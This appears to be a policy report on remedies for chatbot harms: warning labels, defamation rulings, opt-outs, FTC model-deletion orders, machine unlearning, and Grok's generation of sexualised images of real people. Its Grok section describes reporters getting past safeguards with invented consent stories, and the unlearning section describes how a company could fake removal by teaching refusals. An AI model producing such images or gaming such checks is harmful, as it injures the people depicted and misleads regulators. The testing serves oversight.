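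Direct evidence of whether a disclosure remedy makes a chatbot more accurate would require measuring its error rate before and after the remedy. The same measurements would be needed for a similar chatbot under no order, because models often improve anyway. None of the authorities in the tally that accepted notices is known to have required such a measurement, so there is no basis for crediting those notices with improving the products' accuracy.

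### What the experiments found

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested how labels affect users' judgement of an answer. Several of the researchers worked at Meta. Each of the 5,151 participants, American adults who used generative AI at least monthly, saw a screenshot of one chatbot exchange in which a user asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as a starting dose of 500 mg of labetalol instead of 100 mg.

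Some screenshots had no label. Others showed source icons, a high or low confidence label, or a confidence score of 85% or 30%. In one version, the answer itself sounded sure or unsure, for instance by adding that few sources gave the same instructions. The confidence level did not depend on whether the answer was right.

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. In the same groups, correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so a low-confidence marking lowered the rating about as much as an actual error did. This mainly shows how hard the errors were to spot. The marking lowered ratings of right and wrong answers alike, so it made people a little more sceptical but no better at telling them apart.

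The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct and asked about trust again. Participants trusted correct answers far more than wrong ones, and the type of label no longer made a measurable difference. We can't tell from this how long a label's effect would last in daily use, where usually nobody reveals the right answer. The experiment took participants about six and a half minutes on average, and it measured their opinions, not whether they would have acted on the answer or checked it.

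The study also had no group that saw a general warning such as "Le Chat can make mistakes". The closest equivalent was the advice to consult a healthcare professional, which appeared in the labetalol answers, including those with the dangerous dose. People rated medical answers as less accurate than the others, but no group saw the same answers without the advice, so the lower ratings could reflect caution about medicine rather than the effect of the advice.

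*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) tested general disclaimers on 52 participants, most of them men and most with a master's degree. Each read about ten short paragraphs on finance, health or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. The disclaimer on AI paragraphs said the information "may be inaccurate or incomplete". Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for bold disclaimers and 3.12 for paragraphs with no disclaimer, and the differences between placements were not statistically significant.

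People can't be influenced by a disclaimer they haven't seen, so an average of 3.12 suggests many participants misunderstood the question. The experiment also didn't ask anyone to find an error. According to the paper's title, disclaimers "create overconfidence", but the support for this is written comments, including one from a participant who trusted the AI more because the warning made it seem aware of its limits. That reaction is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it is common.

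A general warning may do little because many users already know what it tells them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports, from interview and survey material, that 82% of participants were familiar with hallucinations and 68% said they had encountered one. This supports what Mistral and ScaleUp told AGCM about their users. But more than half of those who had encountered hallucinations said they recognised them mainly by poor content, which would not work for a fluent, plausible account of Erik Brandt's prison sentence.

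*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that general warnings help users detect hallucinations more often. It also predicts that people will be less careful with a university chatbot that shows its warning only on the login page. If that is right, AGCM gained something by accepting permanent warnings next to the chat box.

Many users say they already check AI answers. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 14 said always and 39 said never. These habits are self-reported, and the paper also cites earlier work in which people often ignored the source links a chatbot gave them.

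### Warnings attached to a doubtful answer

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people who trusted a chatbot more did better when its answer was right and worse when it was wrong. A warning that lowers trust in every answer can therefore hurt users when the chatbot is right, as well as help them when it is wrong.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A banner makes users reject one in ten answers they would otherwise have accepted, but they can't tell which ones are wrong. On average, they avoid one error and reject nine correct answers. Now suppose the company instead flags 20 answers as doubtful, including eight of the ten wrong ones. A user who looks up only those 20 catches eight errors and can use the other 80 answers without extra work.

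The flags help only if the system's confidence tracks its accuracy. Even then, users may take an unflagged answer as safe. In interviews with eight young AI users, Warren and colleagues found that people understood "confidence" in different ways. One assumed that a highly confident chatbot had already verified its answer, so she wouldn't need to. She would probably miss the two errors that the company failed to flag. Another said that if a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong, he would be very angry and would probably stop using AI.

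Together with the search-result experiment, earlier experiments summarised by Warren and colleagues suggest that helping people check a particular answer has more effect than general advice to check. In one, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more correct ones. In another, people who checked the sources got better at judging when to rely on the system, though they still sometimes relied on it too much.

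The Italian commitments mostly provide the general advice. DeepSeek's warnings on sensitive topics are more specific, but they depend on the subject of the question rather than on any doubt about the answer, so a correct dose and a dangerous one would carry the same warning.

### The disappearing medical disclaimer

Warnings that companies add voluntarily can also disappear. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and early 2025. They counted answers containing a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

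| Models released in | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety. Two of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never included a disclaimer.

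The study doesn't show that chatbots stopped urging caution, because Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which many people would consider the more useful warning. They also tested the models through developer interfaces, so they would have missed any banners in the companies' own apps. Disclaimers became rarer in answers about medical images too, but the reported average of 1.05% for 2025 doesn't fit the paper's own results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included one for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, which alone would bring a simple average of the four models to about 10%.

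The study did not establish why the disclaimers disappeared. For images, models that made more accurate diagnoses tended to include fewer disclaimers, so developers may have thought them less necessary. The decline may instead have been a side effect of training models to sound more helpful. The models wrote these disclaimers themselves, so a new model could drop them without anyone deciding to remove them. A binding commitment offers some protection because AGCM can fine DeepSeek if its promised warnings disappear, whereas OpenAI was free to release GPT-4.5 without the disclaimers that GPT-3.5 had sometimes given.

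### Warnings as a defence in court

In May 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host associated with the group, was accused of embezzling its money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

OpenAI pointed out in a court filing that a line directly below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Users saw another warning when they logged in, and the terms required them to verify any text before publishing it. In January 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case, although OpenAI had cited its terms, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, the ABA Journal reports.

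*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the ruling at length. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact without trying to verify it. Riehl had seen the warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and was asking about a lawsuit too recent to be in the model's training data. He did not believe the answer and established within 90 minutes that it was false.

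Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that releasing a chatbot known to hallucinate was negligent in itself, but Cason replied that under this standard no company could operate a language model, however careful it was. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Cason cited the warnings and OpenAI's work on reducing hallucinations as evidence against this. Finally, Walters had admitted that the false answer did him no actual damage.

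Walters would have lost even without the warnings, because he could prove neither fault nor damage, although the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025), attributes the result to the warnings and Riehl's disbelief. Erik Brandt would have a better case because he is not a public figure, he lost a client, and the client believed the answer. OpenAI's warning would still count against him if a judge assumed that people who see a warning don't take the answer as fact. The experiments give little support for that assumption, since Warren's participants rated even wrong answers well above the middle of the scale, though they saw no general warning on the screen.

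A Delaware judge was less willing to accept warnings as a defence early in a case. Robby Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker, sued Google over 22 statements by its AI products, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google argued that its warnings prevented any reasonable person from relying on the answers and ruled out actual malice. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. Starbuck's complaint didn't mention the warnings and Google had not put them in evidence, so the judge couldn't tell what they said, how prominent they were or which users had seen them.

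Adams distinguished the Walters ruling because it came after the parties had exchanged evidence. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that the reader believed the statement. Starbuck says he complained to Google before the 22 statements appeared, and that Google's AI deliberately defamed him. Adams noted that Google cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood. Adams's ruling leaves the disclaimer defence open, but Google will have to show what its users saw. A general warning may also be a weaker defence once someone has told the company about a particular false statement.

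In Germany, warnings are less useful as evidence that a company was careful. Munich Regional Court I noted that an injunction against false statements does not depend on fault, so Google could not have avoided one by showing it took precautions. The judges compared AI Overviews to newspaper front pages, where a publisher can be liable for a headline that makes a complete claim by itself, even if readers could learn more from the article inside. Google had labelled the summary as AI-generated and put further information behind a three-dot icon, but the judges did not treat these as a warning of errors, so the effect of a prominent warning remains open. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is set to appeal.

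A legal defence based on warnings also affects a company's incentive to improve its model. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, argues that the Walters ruling encourages AI companies to reduce false output, because the judge gave OpenAI credit for doing so. That is a fair reading, but the ruling required no particular error rate. OpenAI's expert described its efforts as industry-leading, and Walters offered no expert to contradict this. Goldman adds that a company as large as OpenAI effectively sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it. A warning banner costs almost nothing compared with retraining a model, so a company that can reduce its legal risk with a banner has one less reason to pay for retraining.

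## Do opt-outs and deletion orders change a trained model?

An opt-out made after training does not change the existing model and can affect only later ones. A deletion order can make a company destroy the model, but little is known about what companies destroyed under the FTC's orders, and the agency's privacy orders did not require anyone to test later models.

### Objecting after the model has learned

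Suppose Erik Brandt, the accountant in the invented case, uses a social network to post about his work. The company that owns the network collects users' public posts in January, trains a model on them from March to June and releases a chatbot in September. Brandt hears about it in October and fills in the objection form. The company can remove his posts from its files the same day, but the chatbot doesn't look anything up in those files when it answers. Each post shifted the model's weights very slightly during training, as did billions of other passages, and the finished weights don't record which shift came from whom.

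His objection takes effect when the company next assembles training data. Even then, his old posts may still influence the new version, because companies often make one by training an existing model further, starting from its old weights. OpenAI's promise in the Irish complaint likewise covered only future training runs.

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB suggests safeguards for this timing problem. A company could offer an unconditional opt-out from the start and leave a reasonable interval between collecting data and training on them, so that people can object before training begins. Europeans could use Meta's form before its training began in May 2025. OpenAI introduced its form for people who had never used ChatGPT only after the Garante's order, when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were already in service.

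Retraining doesn't help much either if the company has published the model's weights for anyone to download. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *The Deletion Remedy* that a court order to delete Meta's Llama model would not affect the millions of copies that other people hold. A late objection wouldn't affect those copies either.

### How much one person's data matters

GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Wilf-Townsend calculates that the complete works of Shakespeare contain about 1.18 million tokens, or one in every 11 million of that total. Someone who has written 2,000 posts of 30 words each has contributed about 80,000 tokens, or one in 160 million.

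Wilf-Townsend argues that a model trained without Shakespeare might be worse at quoting or imitating him but would write software and translate documents about as well as before. He gives no experimental evidence, but the argument is hard to dispute when Shakespeare makes up so little of the training data. Removing one person's posts would presumably make no measurable difference to anything most people do with a chatbot.

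Brandt, though, cares about what the chatbot tells people about him, not how well it translates. A few documents can change what it says about him, because models memorise some passages word for word. Wilf-Townsend cites an attack in which Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data from ChatGPT. Prompts of this kind have made language models output names and addresses. If Brandt once posted his private phone number and nobody else ever published it, leaving that post out of the training data keeps the number out of the model.

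Erik Brandt can't withdraw what other people have written about him. The chatbot based its false story about his conviction on news reports of the trial. Those reports and a neighbour's post about the trial stay in the training data, because his objection covers only his own posts. An opt-out by name instead of by account would remove more of this text, but it would also remove text about everyone else called Erik Brandt.

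It is hard to establish how many people object, because neither Meta nor OpenAI appears to have published the number, and their agreements with regulators are not known to have required it. The rate is probably low. A person has to learn about the training, find the form and send it before the training starts, and someone who doesn't use the service is unlikely to learn about the training. Regulators in Brazil and Ireland got Meta to improve its forms, so they evidently thought the original ones were too hard to use, but there is no public measurement of how much the new forms helped.

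Even a high objection rate would change the model less than one might expect. If 20% of a network's users objected in time, the company would still train on the posts of the other 80%, who write about the same things in the same languages. Objecting would mainly protect information that nobody else had written down. That protection is useful for a phone number or a medical history, but it doesn't make the chatbot more accurate.

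### What the FTC ordered companies to destroy

Model deletion is meant to remove the weights themselves. A company that unlawfully collects photos usually does so to build something, so if it deletes the photos but keeps the model, it may keep most of what it gained. In September 2019, the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without parental consent but let it keep the algorithm those data had improved. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly for that reason. That November, the agency ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete its algorithms as well as its data.

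The table lists that order and the six main ones that followed, as Wilf-Townsend describes them.

| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Collecting Facebook users' data after falsely telling them it took nothing that identified them | The data, and any "algorithms or equations" that came from it even in part |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition and about what happened to photos in closed accounts | The photos, data about users' faces, and models built even partly with those data |
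| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Unlawfully collecting children's data through a weight-loss app | The data, and models built even partly with it |
| Ring, 2023 | Mishandling customers' video recordings | The recordings, and models developed by reviewing them, unless deletion was technically infeasible |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Breaching children's privacy law on an educational platform | Models built even partly with the unlawfully obtained data |
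| Rite Aid, 2024 | Using face recognition that wrongly identified customers as criminals | The photos and videos, and any models derived from them |
| Avast, 2024 | Selling browsing data after claiming that its software blocked tracking | Specified data, and models, algorithms or software based on it |

The FTC used similar wording against three more companies, X-Mode Social in 2024 and Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla in January 2025. Wilf-Townsend argues that the FTC's 2023 order against Amazon, over children's recordings on the Alexa voice assistant, worked more like an opt-out, though it is often listed as a deletion order. Amazon could keep the models it had already trained and only had to leave the deleted recordings out of later ones.

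Little is known about what these companies destroyed, though Everalbum left the best record. The FTC's complaints don't describe the models or their training in detail. The order against Ring let the company keep whatever it could not feasibly delete. Cambridge Analytica had become insolvent in 2018, so it had no later product for its order to affect.

### Everalbum's next models

Everalbum ran Ever, an app that stored people's photos and grouped them by face. It trained a face recognition model on its users' pictures and public datasets, and also offered the technology to businesses. The FTC ordered it to delete, within thirty days, the photos and videos of people who had asked to close their accounts. Within ninety days, it had to delete every model built with users' biometric data. It also had to delete, by the same deadline, the face embeddings (strings of numbers that represent a face)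 of users who had not expressly consented to them. The company had to confirm each step to the FTC in a sworn statement.

By the time the order became final in May 2021, the company said it had already deleted the data and the algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. The proposed settlement had been public since January, so the order may still have prompted the deletion.

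A year later the company, now called Paravision, filed a compliance report. The FTC published it at a privacy group's request, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. Otherwise, people would have had to file a freedom of information request to read it. Mintz dates the report to January 2022, but Paravision's chief executive signed it on 5 May.

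The report's only sentence on deletion confirms that Paravision submitted the sworn statements on time. The report doesn't give the number of models, describe them, or explain how anyone could check that no copy survived. The FTC had the power to demand records and interview staff, but whether it did so is not public.

Paravision had shut down the Ever app in September 2020 and now sold face recognition only to businesses and governments. It stated that it had trained none of this technology on data from Ever's users. It said the images came from public datasets, from employees who had agreed in writing, and from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area whose contracts required them to obtain consent. Paravision also said its technology ranked among the highest in the world in the Face Recognition Vendor Tests, which the US standards agency NIST runs.

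One year after an order to destroy its models, Paravision was a leading seller of the same kind of model. Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion was probably fair here because the company's other data were public, so most of the old models' commercial value seems to have come from the users' photos. But Paravision's ranking suggests that the photos were easier to replace than this argument implies. The company could buy images of other faces, so deletion may have required little more than buying them and training again.

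An old model can also help train a new one, for instance by generating artificial training images. The order seems to forbid this, since it covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the users' data, but only the company would know whether it had done so. If the sworn statements are true, the faces of Ever's former users are no longer in the product, but Paravision's software can still recognise anyone who walks past a camera running it just as well as before.

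### Rite Aid and the wrong model

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, it lacked reasonable safeguards against false matches, and staff watched innocent customers, banned them from shops or reported them to the police. The main problem was that the system was inaccurate and staff acted on its matches, so collecting the photos lawfully would not have spared those customers.

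The order nevertheless required Rite Aid to delete the customers' images and any model derived from them, and to ask others who had received the images to do the same. But Rite Aid had obtained the system from another company. Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, notes that the models Rite Aid had to delete may not have included the one that produced the false alerts. If the supplier had trained its matching software on other pictures, this requirement would not have stopped it from selling that software to other chains.

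The five-year ban on facial recognition was a much better fit. It covered any supplier's model, and the FTC could enforce it without tracing what data had gone into which system. Because Rite Aid had stopped using the technology in 2020, the ban only prevented the company from resuming. It also protected only people in Rite Aid's shops.

### The case against deletion, and the replies

Christina Lee, a privacy law scholar at George Washington University, argues that the FTC uses one name for two remedies. One takes away what a company gained from unlawful data, as when a court makes a fraudster hand over the profits. The other takes a harmful product off the market, whether or not the data was obtained unlawfully. Margot Kaminski, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, finds the distinction convincing.

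Whether a regulator treats an AI system as a defective product or as an unlawful gain matters because product recalls come in degrees. A manufacturer may have to add a warning, repair the fault, or stop selling the product and refund customers. A regulator that treated a biased face recognition system as a defective product would look for a repair before destroying it, and would have to check whether the repair worked. If the regulator treated the system as an unlawful gain, its accuracy would be irrelevant.

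Lee also objects that deletion often penalises the wrong party, because one company may collect the data, another train a general model on it, and a third adapt that model for its own customers. If a data broker unlawfully sells medical records to a model developer, and a hospital builds a tool for summarising notes on the developer's model, deleting the model disables the hospital's tool but may not affect the broker. Lee accepts that deletion can be justified if the offence is egregious or the potential harm great, but thinks many cases don't meet that standard.

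Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that deleting a model can be disproportionate to the violation. He calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule because it requires deleting a model if any part of its training data was unlawful, however small. In theory, one unlawfully used 500-word blog post could force OpenAI to delete one of its large models. At GPT-4's reported scale, that post would account for about one in every 20 billion training tokens. Anyone with a valid claim over a single post could then threaten the company's existence and demand a settlement far out of proportion to the harm. The New York Times has already asked a court to order the destruction of the GPT models trained on its articles, although its claim concerns far more than one post.

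He proposes that a judge first estimate roughly how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is usually fair. If not, the judge should consider whether the company knew it was breaking the law, compare the harm of keeping the model with the harm of destroying it, and look for a milder order that would work. He compares the problem to a building that crosses a neighbour's boundary. If the builder made an honest mistake and the strip of land is small, courts usually let the building stand and make the builder pay.

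Kaminski replies in Jotwell that valuing the data would bring back the difficulty that made deletion attractive, since regulators and courts have always struggled to put a price on privacy violations. Meredith Whittaker, a former FTC adviser who heads the Signal Foundation, argues in CyberScoop's *The FTC’s biggest AI enforcement tool* that large companies barely notice fines, whereas "the data and the models are where the money is". Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center adds that the threat of deletion makes companies track which data went into which model. A company without such records might have to delete more.

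That last reply also partly answers Lee. If a hospital could lose a tool because its supplier used unlawful data, it has a reason to ask about the data before buying. It may not get a truthful answer, though. Wilf-Townsend notes that training data supply chains are long and opaque, and that even developers often don't know where all their data came from.

Kaminski also thinks both scholars underplay the FTC's own situation. The agency used deletion more often after the Supreme Court's 2021 AMG ruling took away its main way of recovering money, and she suspects officials were building a replacement. The ruling can't explain how deletion orders began, because the Cambridge Analytica order came two years earlier. It probably doesn't threaten them either. Wilf-Townsend argues that an order to delete a model is an injunction of the kind the Supreme Court still allows. No court had tested this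 when he wrote in 2025, because no company had challenged the FTC's authority to order deletion.

Wilf-Townsend concedes that the orders so far were plausibly proportionate, because they seem to have concerned specialised models that depended on the unlawful data. His objection applies most strongly to deleting a general chatbot, which the FTC has never ordered. Individual claims against such a chatbot are almost always tiny, so under his test a million people could each lose separately even if their combined claim was substantial. He acknowledges this weakness and suggests that people bring such claims together.

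### Can a model unlearn?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. If it worked reliably, an objection made after training could still take effect, and a regulator could have only the unlawful part of a model removed. But developers don't design AI systems to be rolled back to an earlier point, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told CyberScoop.

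A company can prepare for objections by dividing its training data into portions, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. When someone objects, the company retrains only the model that learned from that person's data, this time without it. This removes the data's influence entirely, but it suits small prediction tools better than chatbots, which need one large model trained on as much text as possible.

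The methods for large models change the weights after training. Engineers typically train the model a little further to make it less likely to reproduce the unwanted passage, while also training it on other text to preserve its general abilities. A related technique, model editing, targets something broader, such as an artist's style.

A company can easily make removal look successful. Suppose it tries to remove Brandt's phone number, and the chatbot now declines to give the number when asked. The number may be gone, or the model may only have learned to refuse that question. A better test would be to ask in many different wordings, or to train the model briefly on related text and see whether the number comes back. A tester can also compare the altered model with one that was never trained on Brandt's post. If the altered model gives the post's exact wording an unusually high probability,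 traces remain. An unusually low probability also shows that the post was once in the training data.

Unlearning methods did badly on tests of this last kind in MUSE, a July 2024 benchmark. Wilf-Townsend cites its finding that the methods generally failed to prevent such privacy leaks and could make the model worse at other tasks. They also performed poorly when handling repeated requests, a serious drawback for opt-outs because people object one at a time. Newer methods may do better. But unless the order specified a test, a company that promised to "unlearn" someone's data could still report success after teaching its model to refuse a few questions.

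Fine-tuning and output filters don't stop all unwanted output either, so Wilf-Townsend concludes that judges who want a milder remedy than deletion will have to accept imperfect compliance. He also suggests charging the company a fee each time the model produces the unwanted material. The company could choose how to prevent the output, but somebody would have to detect it reliably and decide how close a match must be to count.

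### When European law could require erasure

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB focuses on whether a model still contains personal data, rather than applying a "no bad bytes" rule. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining people's data from it is insignificant, whether through deliberate extraction or ordinary queries. A company that trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous may keep using it, because the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation.

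If personal data remain in the model and the company that trained it also uses it, the authority has to judge case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. A different company that adopts the model should first check, as far as is appropriate, whether the developer trained it lawfully. The hospital in the earlier example therefore has a legal as well as a commercial reason to question its supplier.

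The authority must then choose a proportionate measure, which can go as far as erasing the model. The opinion also mentions unlearning. A company could let people report that a model reproduces their data and show how to trigger it, then try to remove the data. This would let Brandt complain about the existing model, which the opt-out forms don't allow.

The threshold for anonymity is high. The version of ChatGPT from which Google's researchers extracted thousands of memorised passages would have had trouble meeting it if those passages included personal data. Failing to meet it would have allowed an authority to issue an order against the model, but none of the European authorities that acted against OpenAI, Meta or X did so. In principle, the opinion resolves much of Wilf-Townsend's worry about proportionality, but nobody has yet seen how an authority would apply it to a large model in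 use.

### The FTC's retreat from deletion

In 2023 Ben Wiseman, then a senior privacy official at the FTC, told CyberScoop that model deletion was a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement strategy. Hughes and Whitford report that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador described deletion as one of the more extreme measures and said that all options were still available, but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement that did not include deletion.

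The case concerned the dating site OkCupid, which in 2014 gave nearly three million users' photos, with location and demographic data, to Clarifai, a company that develops face recognition. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The site's privacy policy ruled out this kind of sharing, and OkCupid neither told its users nor restricted what Clarifai could do with the photos, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

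The settlement bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. It includes no payment, because the FTC can't fine a company for a first violation of this type, and it doesn't require either company to delete anything. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that, unlike many earlier privacy orders, it also doesn't require them to set up a compliance programme or notify users. The Next Web reports that the prohibition lasts 20 years, while PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) quotes the FTC as calling it permanent.

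An order to be truthful addresses a broken promise, and Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's consumer protection chief, said that the agency "enforces the privacy promises that companies make", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). But the order does nothing about face recognition models trained on the photos. Those models belonged to Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing and the settlement did not bind. Lee describes this gap between the wrongdoer and the model.

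The FTC also left deletion out of a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy, although it had used the remedy in earlier children's cases such as Kurbo and Edmodo. Meador told Hughes and Whitford that the agency did not want to regulate privacy through its settlements and would issue guidance instead. The two settlements are consistent with his statement, but they don't prove that the FTC has given up deletion.

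Clarifai deleted the photos anyway and certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April 2026. On 16 April, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. The Next Web reports that Trahan called this a step in the right direction but said the FTC should never have settled for less. Clarifai had received the photos twelve years earlier, and it did not disclose how long it had used the models.

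## Did the behaviour change when a company promised a technical fix?

Grok's behaviour partly changed. In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people on a huge scale, X announced technical measures to prevent this. The images became much rarer on Grok's public X account, but people could still make them with the separate Grok chatbot. Outsiders know this because anyone with an account could test Grok. Nobody outside X could check its earlier undertaking to keep certain posts out of Grok's training data.

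### What X and xAI changed

X users can tag Grok's public account, which replies in a public post, or open a chat feature inside X. xAI also offers Grok on its own website and in a standalone app. The companies can restrict Grok in one of these places without changing the others.

On about 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures posted on the platform. The Amsterdam District Court (2026) quoted an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, that Grok then produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate was extrapolated from a sample. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a study by the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined more than 20,000 images from Grok's public account and found people in minimal clothing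 in 53% of them. Most of those people appeared to be women.

X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January. On 14 January it announced measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, such as bikinis. The companies' lawyers later said that xAI had strengthened its filters against sexualised images of children on about 4 January, and that by 20 January "stringent technical safeguards" restricted images of real people in revealing clothing. They said these safeguards applied worldwide to the public account, the chat feature inside X and the Grok website, but did not mention the standalone app.

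X made its announcement under pressure, but no authority had set a test for the measures to pass. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had contacted the company on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) called the measures "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open. Malaysia and the Philippines went further and lifted their blocks on Grok.

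### What the tests found

The public account did improve. According to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026), the share of such images had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. This large drop can't simply be credited to the measures X announced on 14 January, because most of it had happened by then. X may have switched on some safeguards before announcing them. The paywall had also reduced the number of images and may have changed the kind of user requesting them.

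About a week after the announcement, the New York Times reported that the account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The article, reproduced in a document of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), suggests that the safeguard targeted particular clothes. The difference may matter little to a woman who never agreed to any such picture. But the public account posts its images where a victim's friends and colleagues can see them, so a large fall in the number of these images there probably prevented a lot of harm.

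The best evidence on the separate chatbot comes from Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, and asked Grok for versions in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. The reporters had agreed to take part, but they told Grok made-up stories in which the person in the photo had not consented.

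In Reuters' tests between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. On 27 and 28 January it did so for 29 of 43, or 67%. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* says Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. Chance is a reasonable explanation, because a gap this wide would appear about one time in ten if each prompt were independent and equally likely to produce a sexualised image.

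The second round took place a week after the date the companies' lawyers gave for the stringent safeguards. A success rate of two in three is hard to reconcile with calling the safeguards stringent, unless the reporters were using the standalone app, which the lawyers had left out of their description.

Some of the prompts may have failed for reasons other than safeguards. Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times across both rounds, but it described a request as inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it didn't respond, displayed a general error message or made a picture of someone else. A tester who counted every failure as a refusal would overestimate how well the safeguards worked.

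In 31 of the 45 successful cases from the first round, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. These warnings did not reliably make Grok refuse, but it is unclear whether they made it any more likely to, because Reuters did not report how many of the unsuccessful prompts included them.

Reuters also tried the same or nearly the same prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time. These refusals make it difficult to blame Grok's results on the limits of current technology, though they don't prove that the other systems would refuse every possible request.

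The Reuters reporters chose their own prompts and did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their figures don't show how often ordinary users succeeded or how Grok handled more extreme requests. They also didn't test Grok before 14 January. It may have refused even less often in December, in which case the companies' measures had some effect that Reuters could not detect.

Other evidence from January is weaker. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. The analysis covers only the conversations AI Forensics had collected and doesn't show how many requests Grok refused. Some of the material may have shown invented adults, whom the announced restrictions didn't cover. More seriously, AI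 Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes images of people suspected of being minors, which the group reported to the French authorities.

Euronews made a single request on 20 January, which Grok refused. Grok added that users could no longer reliably make such images, but a chatbot's description of its own safeguards can't replace testing them.

### The Amsterdam judgment

Offlimits, the Dutch centre against online abuse, demanded on 4 February that the companies stop Grok from making images that undress people without their consent and from making child sexual abuse material. It received no reply. It applied for an urgent hearing on 19 February and served its summons five days later. The companies' lawyers answered on 6 March, rejecting "any suggestion" that Grok's image functions on X or its website allowed either kind of image.

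When the two sides met on 9 March, Offlimits said its tests showed otherwise, and the companies asked for the account, tool, dates and exact prompts it had used. Offlimits made new examples later that day and sent them on 11 March, the day before the hearing. That left the companies little time to investigate, though they had taken a month to answer the original demand.

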